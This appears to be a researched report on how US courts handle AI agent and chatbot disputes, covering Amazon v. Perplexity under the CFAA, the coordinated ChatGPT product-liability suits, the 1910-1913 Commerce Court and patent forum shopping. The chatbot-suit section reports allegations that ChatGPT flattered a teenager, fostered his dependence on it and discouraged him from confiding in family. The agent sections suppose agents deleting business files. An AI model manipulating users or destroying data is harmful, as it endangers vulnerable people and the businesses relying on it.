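In November 2025 Amazon sued in federal court in northern California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It also sued under section 502 of California's Penal Code, the statute the nonprofit used in its Hugging Face suit. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), Amazon's civil claim under the CFAA requires that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information. The conduct must also have crossed state or national borders and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

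On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. It barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and told the company to destroy data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to do so. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so it never took effect.

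On August 4 a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. The decision was the first by a federal appeals court on agents and computer-crime law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, reasoning that shoppers who choose to use an agent will blame the agent if the shopping goes badly.

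### Does a user's permission cover the agent?

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Chesney had concluded that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization even if customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. She had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for entering Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stop.

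The appeal judges struggled to find a comparison. Judge Eric Tung suggested one possible comparison at the hearing, that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that a 1986 law was "not really built" for AI, according to a Stockopedia news report.

The panel ruled that Perplexity had probably never accessed Amazon's computers, without deciding whether the user's permission was enough. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word refers to a person or a company, whereas the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant. EFF, a digital-rights group, had argued that Perplexity itself does not access Amazon's site. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals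 for helping Perplexity gain access.

Under the ruling, a customer who is allowed to log in to Amazon can probably use an agent of this kind there without breaking federal hacking law. But the judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does.

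The result depends heavily on where the software runs. OpenAI's Operator worked through a browser on OpenAI's own servers, which contacted the shops directly. A court could treat that as access by OpenAI. The law could therefore treat two agents differently even when they make the same purchase for the same customer, which fits poorly with the purpose of a law against break-ins.

Permission under a contract is a separate matter, and the panel noted that Amazon can still restrict its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog McCarthy writes for, asks whether Amazon could take action against those customers. He worries that if websites can forbid agents in their terms, people may incur serious liability without knowing it. But he also thinks Amazon has a fair claim to the law's support because it stated its wishes clearly.

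The ruling may help the nonprofit suing OpenAI over Hugging Face. If the person who operates a tool is the one who accesses the computer, then OpenAI accessed it, because OpenAI ran the agents itself with no customer involved. The nonprofit would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. California's courts also need not follow a federal court's reading of section 502. The section covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed, so even Perplexity seems more open to liability than the panel acknowledged, since its servers sent the Assistant its instructions.

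### How well the federal court coped

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case is now back before the trial court.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed a new complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with activity on Perplexity's own servers. If the disputed point is which computers contacted Amazon, the factual basis of the August ruling is in doubt.

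LinkedIn's case against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, shows that a contract claim can succeed. LinkedIn lost a Ninth Circuit ruling under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but then won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray. Amazon's customers agreed to its conditions, but Amazon must show that Perplexity also agreed to them or led customers to break them.

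The change could also move the case to a different court. Contract claims arise under state law, and a federal court can hear them only alongside a federal claim or when the parties come from different states. Amazon and Perplexity both appear to count as Delaware companies for this purpose, so without the hacking claim, Amazon may have to start again in state court.

The federal court did best on publicity, because its opinion is free to read and lawyers across the country analyzed it within days. The judges had no special training in AI, but they described the product accurately. They had help from briefs filed by civil-liberties organizations, retailers, airlines, news publishers and other outside groups, which is more help than a small claim would ever attract.

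It did worse on speed and cost. When Amazon filed its new complaint, more than ten months after it first sued, the court had not issued a final judgment, and the parties had argued mainly about a temporary order. Both sides hired large law firms. The Texas shop with $90,000 in damage could spend that much on a dispute like this before trial.

After Meta declined to remove Amazon from its AI assistant, Muse, Amazon blocked Muse on the evening of September 20 without waiting for a court ruling. It showed users a notice that unauthorized agents violate its conditions. Amazon had failed in ten months to get this kind of block from the federal courts. A platform with good detection tools can decide such a dispute for itself, and a customer or rival who disagrees then has to find a forum.

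### The injury and death suits

The suits over chatbots involve far more serious harm. In October 2024 two public-interest law groups filed what they call the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company. The defendants were the companion-chatbot maker Character.AI, its founders and Google. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine filed what their law firm, Edelson (2026), describes as the first such suit against OpenAI. Raine died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot made him psychologically dependent on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

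There seems to be no official count of these suits. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers 12 suits against OpenAI. By late 2025, the two groups behind the 2024 suit had taken on five more families with claims against Character.AI. Others have followed, including a suit that the founder of a support group filed against OpenAI in May 2026, according to Tech Observer. The total is therefore at least 19 and probably well above that. Five of the eight cases in the original request to group the California suits concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026).

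The claimants mostly rely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective goods. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and keep them talking, tested it too little and failed to warn of the risks. Unlike applicants to a no-fault scheme, they have to prove that a defect or carelessness caused the injury.

### One judge for many cases

California courts can coordinate cases from different counties that share an important question of fact or law. The claimants or defendants file a petition, and a judge decides whether grouping the cases would save work and avoid conflicting rulings. If so, the cases go to a single trial judge, but each claimant keeps a separate lawsuit for their own loss.

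Seven claimants petitioned in November 2025 to have the cases grouped, expecting terabytes of data, many expert witnesses and the same defenses in every case. OpenAI supported the petition, but Raine's father and First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of a woman killed by her son, objected. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026, recommended San Francisco for the group and put all 12 cases on hold until a trial judge took over. The *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the claimants, welcomes the order as a way to deal with shared questions about the design of GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model at issue.

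Murphy's order does not record the two objectors' arguments, but they had an obvious reason to worry. Raine's parents had sued about three months before most of the others and now had to wait for them. OpenAI benefits from the delay and from having to produce documents and witnesses only once.

Federal courts have a similar procedure. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (JPML), a group of seven federal judges, can send related cases from federal courts across the country to one judge. It granted 21 of the 32 requests it considered in 2025, and 158 such groups of cases were pending in January 2026, according to the law firm Dechert. The JPML's *Panel Orders* list groups on social-media addiction and on child sexual exploitation on the gaming platform Roblox. There appears to be no group for chatbot cases so far.

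The federal judge handles only the stages before trial, and any remaining cases then go back to the courts they came from. A California coordination judge can also hold the trials. Neither system can take cases from the other, so OpenAI could face one judge for its California cases, a second for the federal ones and more in other states.

Grouping similar cases before one judge gives the courts much of what people want from a specialized court. The judge spends years on the same product, learns how the company tests it and settles each shared dispute once. Lawyers can divide the cost of experts among many clients. The arrangement is temporary, and the cases exist before anyone chooses the judge, which leaves less room for a company to influence the appointment. But a mistaken ruling affects every case in the group.

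A later case can move faster because the claimant can use documents that others have already fought to obtain. The California suits over social-media addiction, coordinated in 2022, did not reach their first jury until early 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that the legal fights over AI are now in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, and are heading toward juries.

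The judge's orders and any trials are public, but settlements are often confidential. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the 2024 suit and several others without disclosing the terms. Because the cases settled, no jury decided on the evidence.

### What carries over from chatbots to agents

The same procedure applies fully to cases about agents, because the coordination rules do not depend on the type of product. Some of the legal arguments apply less well. OpenAI can argue against the families that a person made the final decision, but a developer cannot say this when an agent deletes a company's files. Developers have also argued that chatbot output is protected speech, which is a weak defense when the complaint is about a deleted file or an unwanted payment.

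First County Bank's case is the closest to an agent dispute. According to the estate, the woman who died had never used ChatGPT, so she had not accepted its terms of service. OpenAI therefore cannot hold her estate to an arbitration clause, just as a developer could not hold the Texas shop to one.

But coordination will be harder to justify for many agent cases. The ChatGPT claimants complain about the same design features of one company's model. Agents built on one model may have different deployers, permissions and tasks, so the causes of the losses may have little in common. The procedure would work best after a single event, such as a faulty update that made one agent delete the records of 10,000 small businesses. One judge could decide whether the update was defective and leave each business to prove its loss. But if each had lost only $500, few lawyers would take the cases individually,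 and there might be too few lawsuits to coordinate.

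## The US Commerce Court of 1910 to 1913

Coordination puts related lawsuits before one judge only until those lawsuits end. In 1910 Congress created a permanent court, the US Commerce Court, to hear every challenge to the orders of the federal railroad regulator. It lasted less than three years, and the Senate removed one of its five judges for profiting from his office. *Commerce Court* (Karst, 1986) notes that people regularly offer its history as a "cautionary tale" when someone proposes a specialized federal court. Supporters of an AI court can expect to hear it too. The usual account, that the railroads captured the court, is only partly right.

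### Why Congress wanted a single court

The regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), was created in 1887 and ruled on complaints from shippers, the businesses that sent goods by rail. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, its rate orders took effect unless a court blocked them, and a railroad could ask a federal court in any district to do that.

Railroads often asked judges to block ICC orders. In the second half of 1908, the ICC faced 16 new suits against its orders, according to ICC figures that President Taft (1910) gave Congress in his *Message Regarding Economic Legislation*. Railroads requested preliminary injunctions in 12 of the suits, and judges granted six and refused six. A year later, the Supreme Court had decided only one of the 16. The ICC complained that a railroad lost nothing by suing, because it kept collecting the higher rate in the meantime and seldom had to refund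 more than a fraction of it.

Taft wanted faster and more consistent decisions from judges who could master the technical evidence. Supporters of the court had been making such arguments for years. Merrill (2011), a law professor at Columbia, writes in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* that Congress left the court out of the 1906 act only because President Theodore Roosevelt firmly opposed it. Taft also thought that defending its own orders in court made the ICC partisan, and he wanted the Justice Department to take over that work.

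### Five judges in Washington

*An Act To create a commerce court* (1910) gave the new court exclusive jurisdiction over suits to block ICC orders and over most suits to enforce them. Taft appointed five new circuit judges, who ranked just below the Supreme Court, for first terms of one to five years, so that one place would open each year. The Chief Justice would then fill each place with a sitting circuit judge for five years. From 1915, judges would have to wait at least a year between terms. All the judges had life tenure on the federal bench, even if the Commerce Court was abolished.

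Case concentration was therefore as high as it could be, while judge concentration was meant to be temporary. Revesz, a law professor who compares several such courts in *Specialized Courts and the Administrative Lawmaking System*, describes the plan as a temporary rotation of generalist judges. The rotation barely began, because the first five judges were all new appointees and the court closed before three of them had finished their terms.

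Congress also tried to stop railroads from winning by delay. An ICC order stayed in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspended it. In an emergency, a single judge could suspend an order for up to 60 days, but only after notifying the government and finding, on evidence, that the railroad would otherwise suffer irreparable damage. The losing side could appeal directly to the Supreme Court, which had to hear these appeals before all other cases except criminal ones. The Attorney General defended the ICC's orders, but shippers could join a case and continue it even if the government gave up.

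Martin Knapp, the presiding judge, had been chairman of the ICC, so he would have been a strange choice if the appointments were meant to favor the railroads.

### How the court ruled

The court opened on February 8, 1911, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Commerce Court* (1995). In a 1928 count that Merrill reproduces, Felix Frankfurter and James Landis found that the court took in 94 cases and made 43 decisions. The losing side appealed in 22 cases, and the Supreme Court reversed 13, modified two and affirmed seven.

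The Supreme Court reversed the Commerce Court most often at the start. Merrill reports that it overturned four of the first five decisions it reviewed, and Revesz gives a figure of nine out of 11 for the first two years. The final total was 13 reversals, so the Supreme Court reversed only four of the remaining 11 decisions, and the two courts were evidently disagreeing less by the end.

It is harder to establish how often the Commerce Court ruled against the ICC. Merrill quotes a critic who wrote in *Collier's* magazine in February 1912 that the court had upset the ICC's rulings "in practically every important case". The critic was hostile to the court, and "important" is open to interpretation. Revesz writes that the court reversed many ICC decisions that had favored shippers, but gives no number. A useful figure would also have to count the cases that railroads brought and lost.

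The main dispute was over how closely judges should review the ICC's decisions. By about 1910 the Supreme Court was moving toward a more deferential rule. The ICC would settle questions of fact, such as whether a rate was reasonable, and judges would step in only if substantial evidence was lacking. Appeals courts treat jury verdicts in much the same way. The Commerce Court used the evidence the ICC had collected but drew its own conclusions.

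Suppose the ICC sets a rate of 60 cents, the railroad wants 70, and the judge would have chosen 65. Under the Supreme Court's rule, the judge has to uphold the ICC's rate if there is decent evidence for it, whereas Knapp's approach would allow the judge to cancel the order.

As ICC chairman, Knapp asked Congress to state in the act that the new court would have no powers beyond those of the existing courts, and Congress agreed. Merrill reads this clause as an attempt to lock in the Supreme Court's deference to the ICC. A year or so later, as a judge on the new court, Knapp tested that limit by second-guessing the ICC's decisions.

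### The impeachment of Robert Archbald

Robert Archbald had been a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania before he joined the Commerce Court. In February 1912 an ICC commissioner brought Taft allegations about Archbald's business dealings, according to *The Impeachment and Trial of Robert W. Archbald* in Cannon's Precedents, an official record of House procedure. Taft had the Attorney General investigate and then passed the papers to the House of Representatives. On July 11 the House impeached Archbald by 223 votes to 1.

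The best-known deal involved culm, a coal waste that had become valuable as fuel. According to Davidson (2022) in *Federal Judge Is Impeached for Profiting from His Office*, Archbald's associate tried to buy a heap of culm from the Erie Railroad, which refused to sell. Archbald then took over the negotiations, using Commerce Court stationery, and arranged to buy the heap for $3,500 and sell it to another railroad for $35,000. The resale stalled, and the newspapers found out about the deal.

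Davidson writes that neither railroad had a case before Archbald, but the first article of impeachment alleged otherwise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Impeachment Grounds* (1998), the article charged that Archbald used his position to influence a company with litigation pending in his court, so that it would sell him and a partner a subsidiary's assets. The Senate convicted him on that article by a wider margin than on any other.

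| Article | Charge | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Influencing a company with a pending case to make a profitable deal with him | 68 | 5 |
| 3 | Using his office to obtain a lease from a company with pending cases | 60 | 11 |
| 4 | Secret contact with one side's lawyer in a pending case | 52 | 20 |
| 5 | Taking a gift from a man he had tried to help get a lease from a potential litigant | 66 | 6 |
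| 13 | A general pattern of using his offices to get credit and hidden interests in contracts | 42 | 20 |

Conviction required two-thirds of the senators voting, so article 13 passed with exactly the votes it needed. The Senate acquitted him on the other eight articles. Most of those concerned his years as a trial judge, and some senators doubted that they could remove him for conduct in an earlier post.

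Article 4 bears most directly on the court's decisions. Archbald wrote to a lawyer, Helm Bruce, to ask how he should read a witness's testimony, and didn't tell the other side. In the typed record the witness said "We did apply it there", and someone had added the word "not" in ink. A senator wanted to ask Archbald whether he had made the change. After an hour behind closed doors, the Senate decided not to allow the question.

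The case against Archbald was that he had an "overweening desire to make gainful bargains" with people who had cases before him or soon might (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2017). He maintained that he had done nothing wrong. On January 13, 1913, the Senate removed him and voted 39 to 35 to bar him from federal office for life.

### Two vetoes and a third bill

Members of Congress called for the court's abolition within a few months of its opening, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court, 1910-1913*. Within a month of the impeachment, Congress passed a bill to abolish the court, but Taft vetoed it. Karst counts two vetoes in 1912.

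Taft left office in March 1913. His successor, Woodrow Wilson, signed a third bill on October 22, and the court closed on December 31. Many members of Congress wanted to get rid of the judges too, and earlier versions of the bill would have abolished their posts, but the final version let the four remaining judges continue on other federal courts.

### Corruption, a shared outlook or the court's design

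Opponents of the court said it was biased toward the railroads, and Archbald's conviction seemed to confirm this. A run of rulings for railroads could have come from a corrupt judge, from a view of the law that most judges of the period shared, or from the way Congress had designed the court. The cause matters to anyone designing a new court, because removing a corrupt judge does not correct a jurisdiction that favors one side.

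Archbald's corruption was serious, but it explains little of the court's record. The act required a majority of the court, at least three judges, to agree on every decision, so Archbald could not decide a case alone. The House impeached none of the other four judges. In the culm deal, Archbald asked the railroad for a favor, whereas capture would more naturally involve railroads trying to influence the court. His letter to Bruce may have affected one case. Calls to abolish the court had begun well before the charges against him reached Taft.

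An outlook shared with other federal judges fits the evidence better. Ordinary federal judges had granted half of the injunctions that railroads requested in 1908. A lower court had also permanently blocked an ICC order in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad Company* (1911), which reached the Supreme Court just as the Commerce Court was starting work. Merrill traces the whole dispute to years of aggressive review by generalist judges, which had caused a political crisis before the Commerce Court existed. Knapp and his colleagues seem to have continued this aggressive review while the Supreme Court was abandoning it.

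Frankfurter and Landis took a similar view. They credited the judges with "undoubted courage and disinterestedness" but faulted their legal wisdom. Revesz quotes them to support his conclusion that the charge of bias "may have been unfounded". Still, this evidence doesn't rule out that the Commerce Court was harsher on the ICC than other courts were. Preliminary injunctions in 1908 are only roughly comparable to final decisions in 1912, and the Commerce Court's judges could have held the general outlook more strongly than other judges did.

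The design did bias the court in one respect. In *Procter & Gamble v. United States* (1912), the Supreme Court held that the Commerce Court could hear challenges only to affirmative orders, roughly those in which the ICC had required something. It ruled that the Commerce Court should not have heard the case, because the ICC had only denied Procter & Gamble, which owned private rail cars, a refund of charges that the company considered illegal. The Supreme Court ruled the same way in *Hooker v. Knapp* (1912), in which shippers wanted the top rate between Cincinnati and Chattanooga cut from 76 cents to 60 and the ICC had refused to cut it that far.

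A railroad that lost at the ICC could therefore go to the Commerce Court, but a shipper whose complaint the ICC had rejected could not. In the remaining cases, the court either upheld the ICC's order or set it aside, and setting it aside usually helped a railroad. Even neutral judges would therefore have built up a record that looked friendly to railroads. The two rulings also show that some of the Supreme Court's reversals did not correct a decision that had favored a railroad.

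Congress had transferred the existing powers of the ordinary courts to the Commerce Court, so this imbalance presumably predated it. Concentrating the cases in one court made the imbalance more visible, because critics could now blame five judges for every unpopular ruling. It also made conflicts of interest harder to manage. A trial judge who did business with the Erie Railroad could step aside from the Erie's cases, but a Commerce Court judge who did business with several railroads would have had to step aside from most of the court's cases.

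An AI court could have the same defect if it heard only developers' appeals against a safety regulator, because people whose complaints the regulator had rejected could not bring their cases to it. A court that heard damage claims, such as the one from the Texas shop, would avoid this because the victims would bring the cases.

George Dix's 1964 study, *The Death of the Commerce Court*, argued, in Merrill's summary, that Congress abolished the court because it did not want a tribunal beyond its control to settle controversial questions about railroad rates. The early calls for abolition fit that explanation. Merrill adds that the Supreme Court seems to have treated the new court as a rival, and that the court's enemies in Congress could quote the Supreme Court's harsh language. So the best-documented pressure on the Commerce Court came from politicians who wanted it to support the ICC. The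 evidence that railroads as a group had steered it is much weaker.

### Where the cases went

Challenges to ICC orders returned to the ordinary federal trial courts, where a panel of three judges now heard each one. Cases still pending at the Commerce Court went to the district where the petitioning party resided.

Generalist judges did not always side with the ICC after that. In *United States v. Illinois Central Railroad Company*, which reached the Supreme Court in 1917, three trial judges had canceled an ICC order setting a hearing on coal companies' complaints about a shortage of rail cars. But the law had become much more favorable to the ICC. By 1918 judges were reviewing only the evidence the ICC had collected, and they accepted its findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. That year, in *Manufacturers Railway v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld a trial court's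 dismissal of two challenges to ICC orders.

The abolition does not explain all of this, because the Supreme Court had started to adopt the deferential rule before the Commerce Court opened. Merrill thinks the Commerce Court's collapse helped to entrench the rule, though. Nobody seems to have compared how often railroads won before 1911, during the court's life and after 1913. If the Commerce Court had survived until 1918, its judges would have had to follow the same rule as other judges.

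## US patent cases and the courts that sought them

The Commerce Court closed within three years, but the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit has heard patent appeals from the whole country since 1982. Congress left patent trials with the ordinary federal trial courts. Patent owners could sue almost anywhere, and they took a large share of their suits to one or two judges in Texas. Congress therefore concentrated patent appeals by statute, while patent owners concentrated trials by choosing where to sue.

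A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. An owner who sues for infringement has to show that the defendant's product or process falls within the patent. The defendant can argue that the patent is invalid, for instance because the invention was obvious.

### Why Congress created the Federal Circuit

Before 1982, patent appeals went to the regional federal appeals courts, known as circuits, which differed widely in how they treated patents. By 1982, the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, had not upheld a patent in 25 years, according to a source cited in Lemley's *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026).

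Congress set up the Hruska Commission in 1972 because the appeals courts had too many cases, and patent lawyers took the opportunity to ask for a single court. Two of them, James Gambrell and Donald Dunner, collected 240 survey responses from patent attorneys. About 48 percent called differences in how the circuits applied the law a "major problem". Gambrell and Dunner also complained about the money both sides spent on "jockeying for a post position", as Atkinson, Marco and Turner (2008) recount in *The Economics of a Centralized Judiciary*.

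The Commission recommended a national appeals court for difficult questions but rejected a separate patent court. Congress created the Federal Circuit anyway, after several more years of lobbying. The court hears nearly all patent appeals, but it also hears other kinds of appeal, so its judges are only partly specialized.

### How often patents survived

The lawyers were right that the circuits differed. Atkinson and colleagues studied published decisions from 1953 to 2002 and grouped the trial courts by circuit. Before the Federal Circuit opened, an owner who sued in the most favorable circuit, the Tenth, was about 52 percentage points more likely to have the patent upheld than a similar owner in the least favorable, the Third. Afterwards the difference was about 25 points. Atkinson and colleagues call their evidence for greater uniformity weak, and even a 25-point difference gives an owner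 good reason to care where the trial takes place.

Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether patent owners shopped for courts. Up to 1977, owners were five to nine percentage points more likely to sue in their home circuit if it had recently upheld patents ten percentage points more often than the national average. After 1977 the effect disappeared. They conclude that owners expected the Federal Circuit to be created. That seems doubtful, because the Hruska Commission had rejected such a court only two years earlier. The Federal Circuit probably deserves less credit for ending this kind of shopping than its supporters give it.

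Its effect on the outcome of cases is clearer. According to Lemley, courts upheld 36 percent of litigated patents in the 1970s and about 55 percent in the decades since. Henry and Turner (2006), in *The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's Impact on Patent Litigation*, looked for when the rates shifted. They estimate that the chance that a trial court would uphold a patent rose by 26 percentage points in 1982, and that the chance that the appeals court would refuse to affirm a finding of invalidity rose by 29 points in 1983.

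### Was the new court biased toward patent owners?

These figures gave the Federal Circuit a reputation as a pro-patent court. Patent lawyers' lobbying had helped create the court, and patent owners then won validity disputes more often, which looks like capture.

But Henry and Turner found no similar shift on infringement. The Federal Circuit was no more reluctant than its predecessors to affirm a ruling that the defendant had not infringed. *Across Five Eras* (2016), their later study of decisions from 1929 to 2006, dates the rise in findings of validity to around 1983 and a fall in findings of infringement to around 1991. *Patent Law, the Federal Circuit, and the Supreme Court* (2004) describes patents under the older law as "rarely valid, but if valid, broadly enforced". A court that simply favored patent owners would also have kept enforcing patents broadly.

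Supporters of the 1982 act also appear to have wanted some of the change. A statute already required courts to presume that a patent was valid, and the Federal Circuit enforced that presumption by demanding clear and convincing evidence of invalidity. The Supreme Court had widened the range of patentable inventions in 1980 and 1981, before the Federal Circuit existed.

Another possibility is that the mix of cases changed, because patent owners sue on weaker patents when the law becomes more favorable to them. This could explain a slow drift in the figures, but it is a less convincing explanation for a jump in 1982 and 1983, because many of the cases then before the courts must have begun under the old system.

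The tilt on validity therefore seems real, but capture by an industry doesn't explain it well. The big technology companies both own patents and are sued for infringing them. Apple and Samsung were among the ten companies that received the most US patents in 2020. In 2025 they were the two most frequent defendants in patent suits, according to The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026). Neither would consistently benefit from a court that always sides with patent owners. AI developers would nearly always be defendants in a court for harm by AI agents, so their interest in its rulings would be much more consistent.

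A court's bias toward one side can do harm even if nobody planned it. *The Federal Circuit Enriched Patent Owners Without Eliciting Better Inventions* links the Federal Circuit's early rulings to an 11.7 percent rise in the commercial value of patents, with no significant gain in the technological quality of the inventions.

The Supreme Court corrected several of the Federal Circuit's rules. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), it ended the practice of almost automatically granting injunctions to patent owners who won. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), it made obviousness easier to prove, and in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it limited patents on abstract ideas. It made these corrections more than 20 years after the Federal Circuit opened, whereas it had begun reversing the Commerce Court almost at once. Because every patent appeal went to the Federal Circuit, no other circuit could reach a different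 answer and alert the justices to a problem.

### How Marshall, Texas, attracted patent suits

Patent cases became concentrated in certain trial courts for a different reason, the venue rules. These rules determine which of the federal districts with power over the defendant may hear a case. In 1988 Congress loosened the general venue statute, and the Federal Circuit held in 1990 that the change applied to patent suits. A company that sold its products nationwide could then face a patent suit in practically any district.

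The Eastern District of Texas has no large city or technology center. T. John Ward became a judge in Marshall, a town of about 23,000 people, in 1999 and later said that he "sought out patent cases". Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025), in *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?*, report that patent filings in the district rose from 32 in 2002 to more than 200 in 2006. Klerman and Reilly give its share of all US patent suits from 2007, alongside those of two districts with more obvious links to the defendants:

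| District | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Texas | 13% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 23% | 24% | 28% | 44% |
| Delaware | 6% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 14% | 18% | 22% | 19% | 8% |
| Northern California | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

The jump in 2012 came partly from a change in how patent owners filed suits. Owners in east Texas used to sue many unrelated companies in one case, so in 2010 the district had 10 percent of the cases but 25 percent of the defendants. Congress restricted such joint suits in 2011, and owners began filing a separate suit against each company, which raised the number of cases.

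Owners could also choose their judge. They picked a town from a menu in the court's electronic filing system, and a public order stated what share of each town's cases went to each judge. For much of the decade after Ward retired in 2011, every patent case filed in Marshall went to his successor, Rodney Gilstrap, who received 1,686 of them in 2015.

The procedures in those courtrooms helped owners at almost every stage:

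| Measure | Eastern Texas | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided by summary judgment (a ruling without trial), 2000 to mid-2015 | 0.8% | 3.7% in all other districts |
| Average number of defendants per patent case, 2010 | 13 | 3.9 in Northern California |
| Requests to transfer a case elsewhere that succeeded, 1991–2010 | 34.5% | Over half in most other major patent districts |
| Requests to pause a case while the Patent Office re-examined the patent that succeeded | About a third | Over half nationwide |
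| Time allowed for discovery | 9 months | 18 months in Northern California |
| Jury trials won by the owner | 72% | 61% nationwide |

Suppose a patent owner demands $500,000 from a phone maker, and a full defense would cost $3 million. In Marshall, the phone maker will probably fail to move the case to another court. It needs the judge's permission even to ask for summary judgment, and within months it must hand over every relevant document, even if the owner hasn't requested it. It will probably pay, however weak the patent is. Companies that own patents but make no products, which critics call patent trolls, filed most of the district's cases. They have few documents to produce, so discovery costs them little.

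Appeals did little to restrain this. The Federal Circuit normally hears a case only after final judgment, and most patent cases settle long before that. It also defers to the trial judge on scheduling and discovery. Starting in 2008, it took the unusual step of issuing emergency orders, ten over several years, that forced the district to transfer cases. Yet the share of patent cases the district transferred fell from 9 percent in 2000–2008 to 5 percent afterwards.

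### From Marshall to Waco and back

In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the Supreme Court held that for patent suits a US company "resides" only in the state where it is incorporated. A patent owner can now sue the company in that state, or in a district where it has infringed and has a regular place of business. Apple closed its two stores in the Eastern District of Texas to avoid having a place of business there. The district's share of patent cases fell from more than 40 percent to 10 percent within a few years, according to the law firm Finnegan.

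Many of the cases moved to the Western District of Texas, which includes Austin, where most large technology companies have offices. Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the district's only judge in Waco in 2018 and promoted his court at patent conferences and on law-firm webcasts. Waco received five patent cases in the two years before his appointment and more than 2,000 in his first three years, nearly a quarter of the national total.

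Albright offered fast schedules and seldom granted transfers. Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, the Federal Circuit overturned more than 20 of his refusals to transfer a case. Gugliuzza and Anderson report that all the other federal appeals courts together granted one request to overturn such a refusal over roughly the same period.

In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned among twelve judges across the district. Albright's new patent cases fell from more than 700 in 2022 to 124 in 2024 (Curriden, 2025, *Judge Gilstrap Again the King of Patent Litigation*). Because the order changed neither patent law nor the venue rules, the drop is good evidence that patent owners had filed in Waco to get Albright. But Gilstrap received 795 new cases in 2024, so random assignment in one district had helped to send owners back to another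 where they could still choose their judge.

The Eastern District received 1,245 patent suits in 2025, more than the Western District and Delaware combined. Judge Gilstrap had 19 percent of all new US patent cases, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026). Casady (2026) reports in *Data Shows Texas Remains Center of Patent Litigation Universe* that Texas handled 40.4 percent of the country's patent litigation from 2023 through 2025. *TC Heartland* reduced patent owners' choice of court for a while, but many defendants have offices or stores in Texas, and owners can still sue foreign companies in any district.

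Albright announced in April 2026 that he would step down at the end of August. As of September 2025, he had 446 undecided motions, nearly twice as many as any other trial judge in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, according to Bloomberg Law's *Albright Leaves Hundreds of Cases for Busy Colleagues to Finish* (2026). His colleagues inherit the cases without his patent experience, which is a risk in any plan that relies on one expert judge.

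### Forum selling and court capture

Klerman and Reilly attribute the Eastern District's pursuit of patent cases mainly to its judges' motives. Ward and other judges said they found patent cases interesting. The cases also brought the judges national attention and brought money to the town of Marshall. A hotel manager there said that 90 percent of one month's business came from the law firms trying a single patent case. Klerman and Reilly doubt that the judges foresaw these benefits at the start, but think the benefits would have been hard to give up later.

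In *Court Capture* (2018), Anderson puts more weight on the court's relationship with the people who benefited from it. He points to judges leaving for law firms, a local economy that depended on lawsuits, and close ties between judges and plaintiffs' lawyers. Klerman and Reilly report that three of the district's judges, a quarter of those who served in the period, left for private practice in less than four years. Only about 4 percent of federal judges nationwide did so over four decades. Three judges are too few to prove much, but the difference is large.

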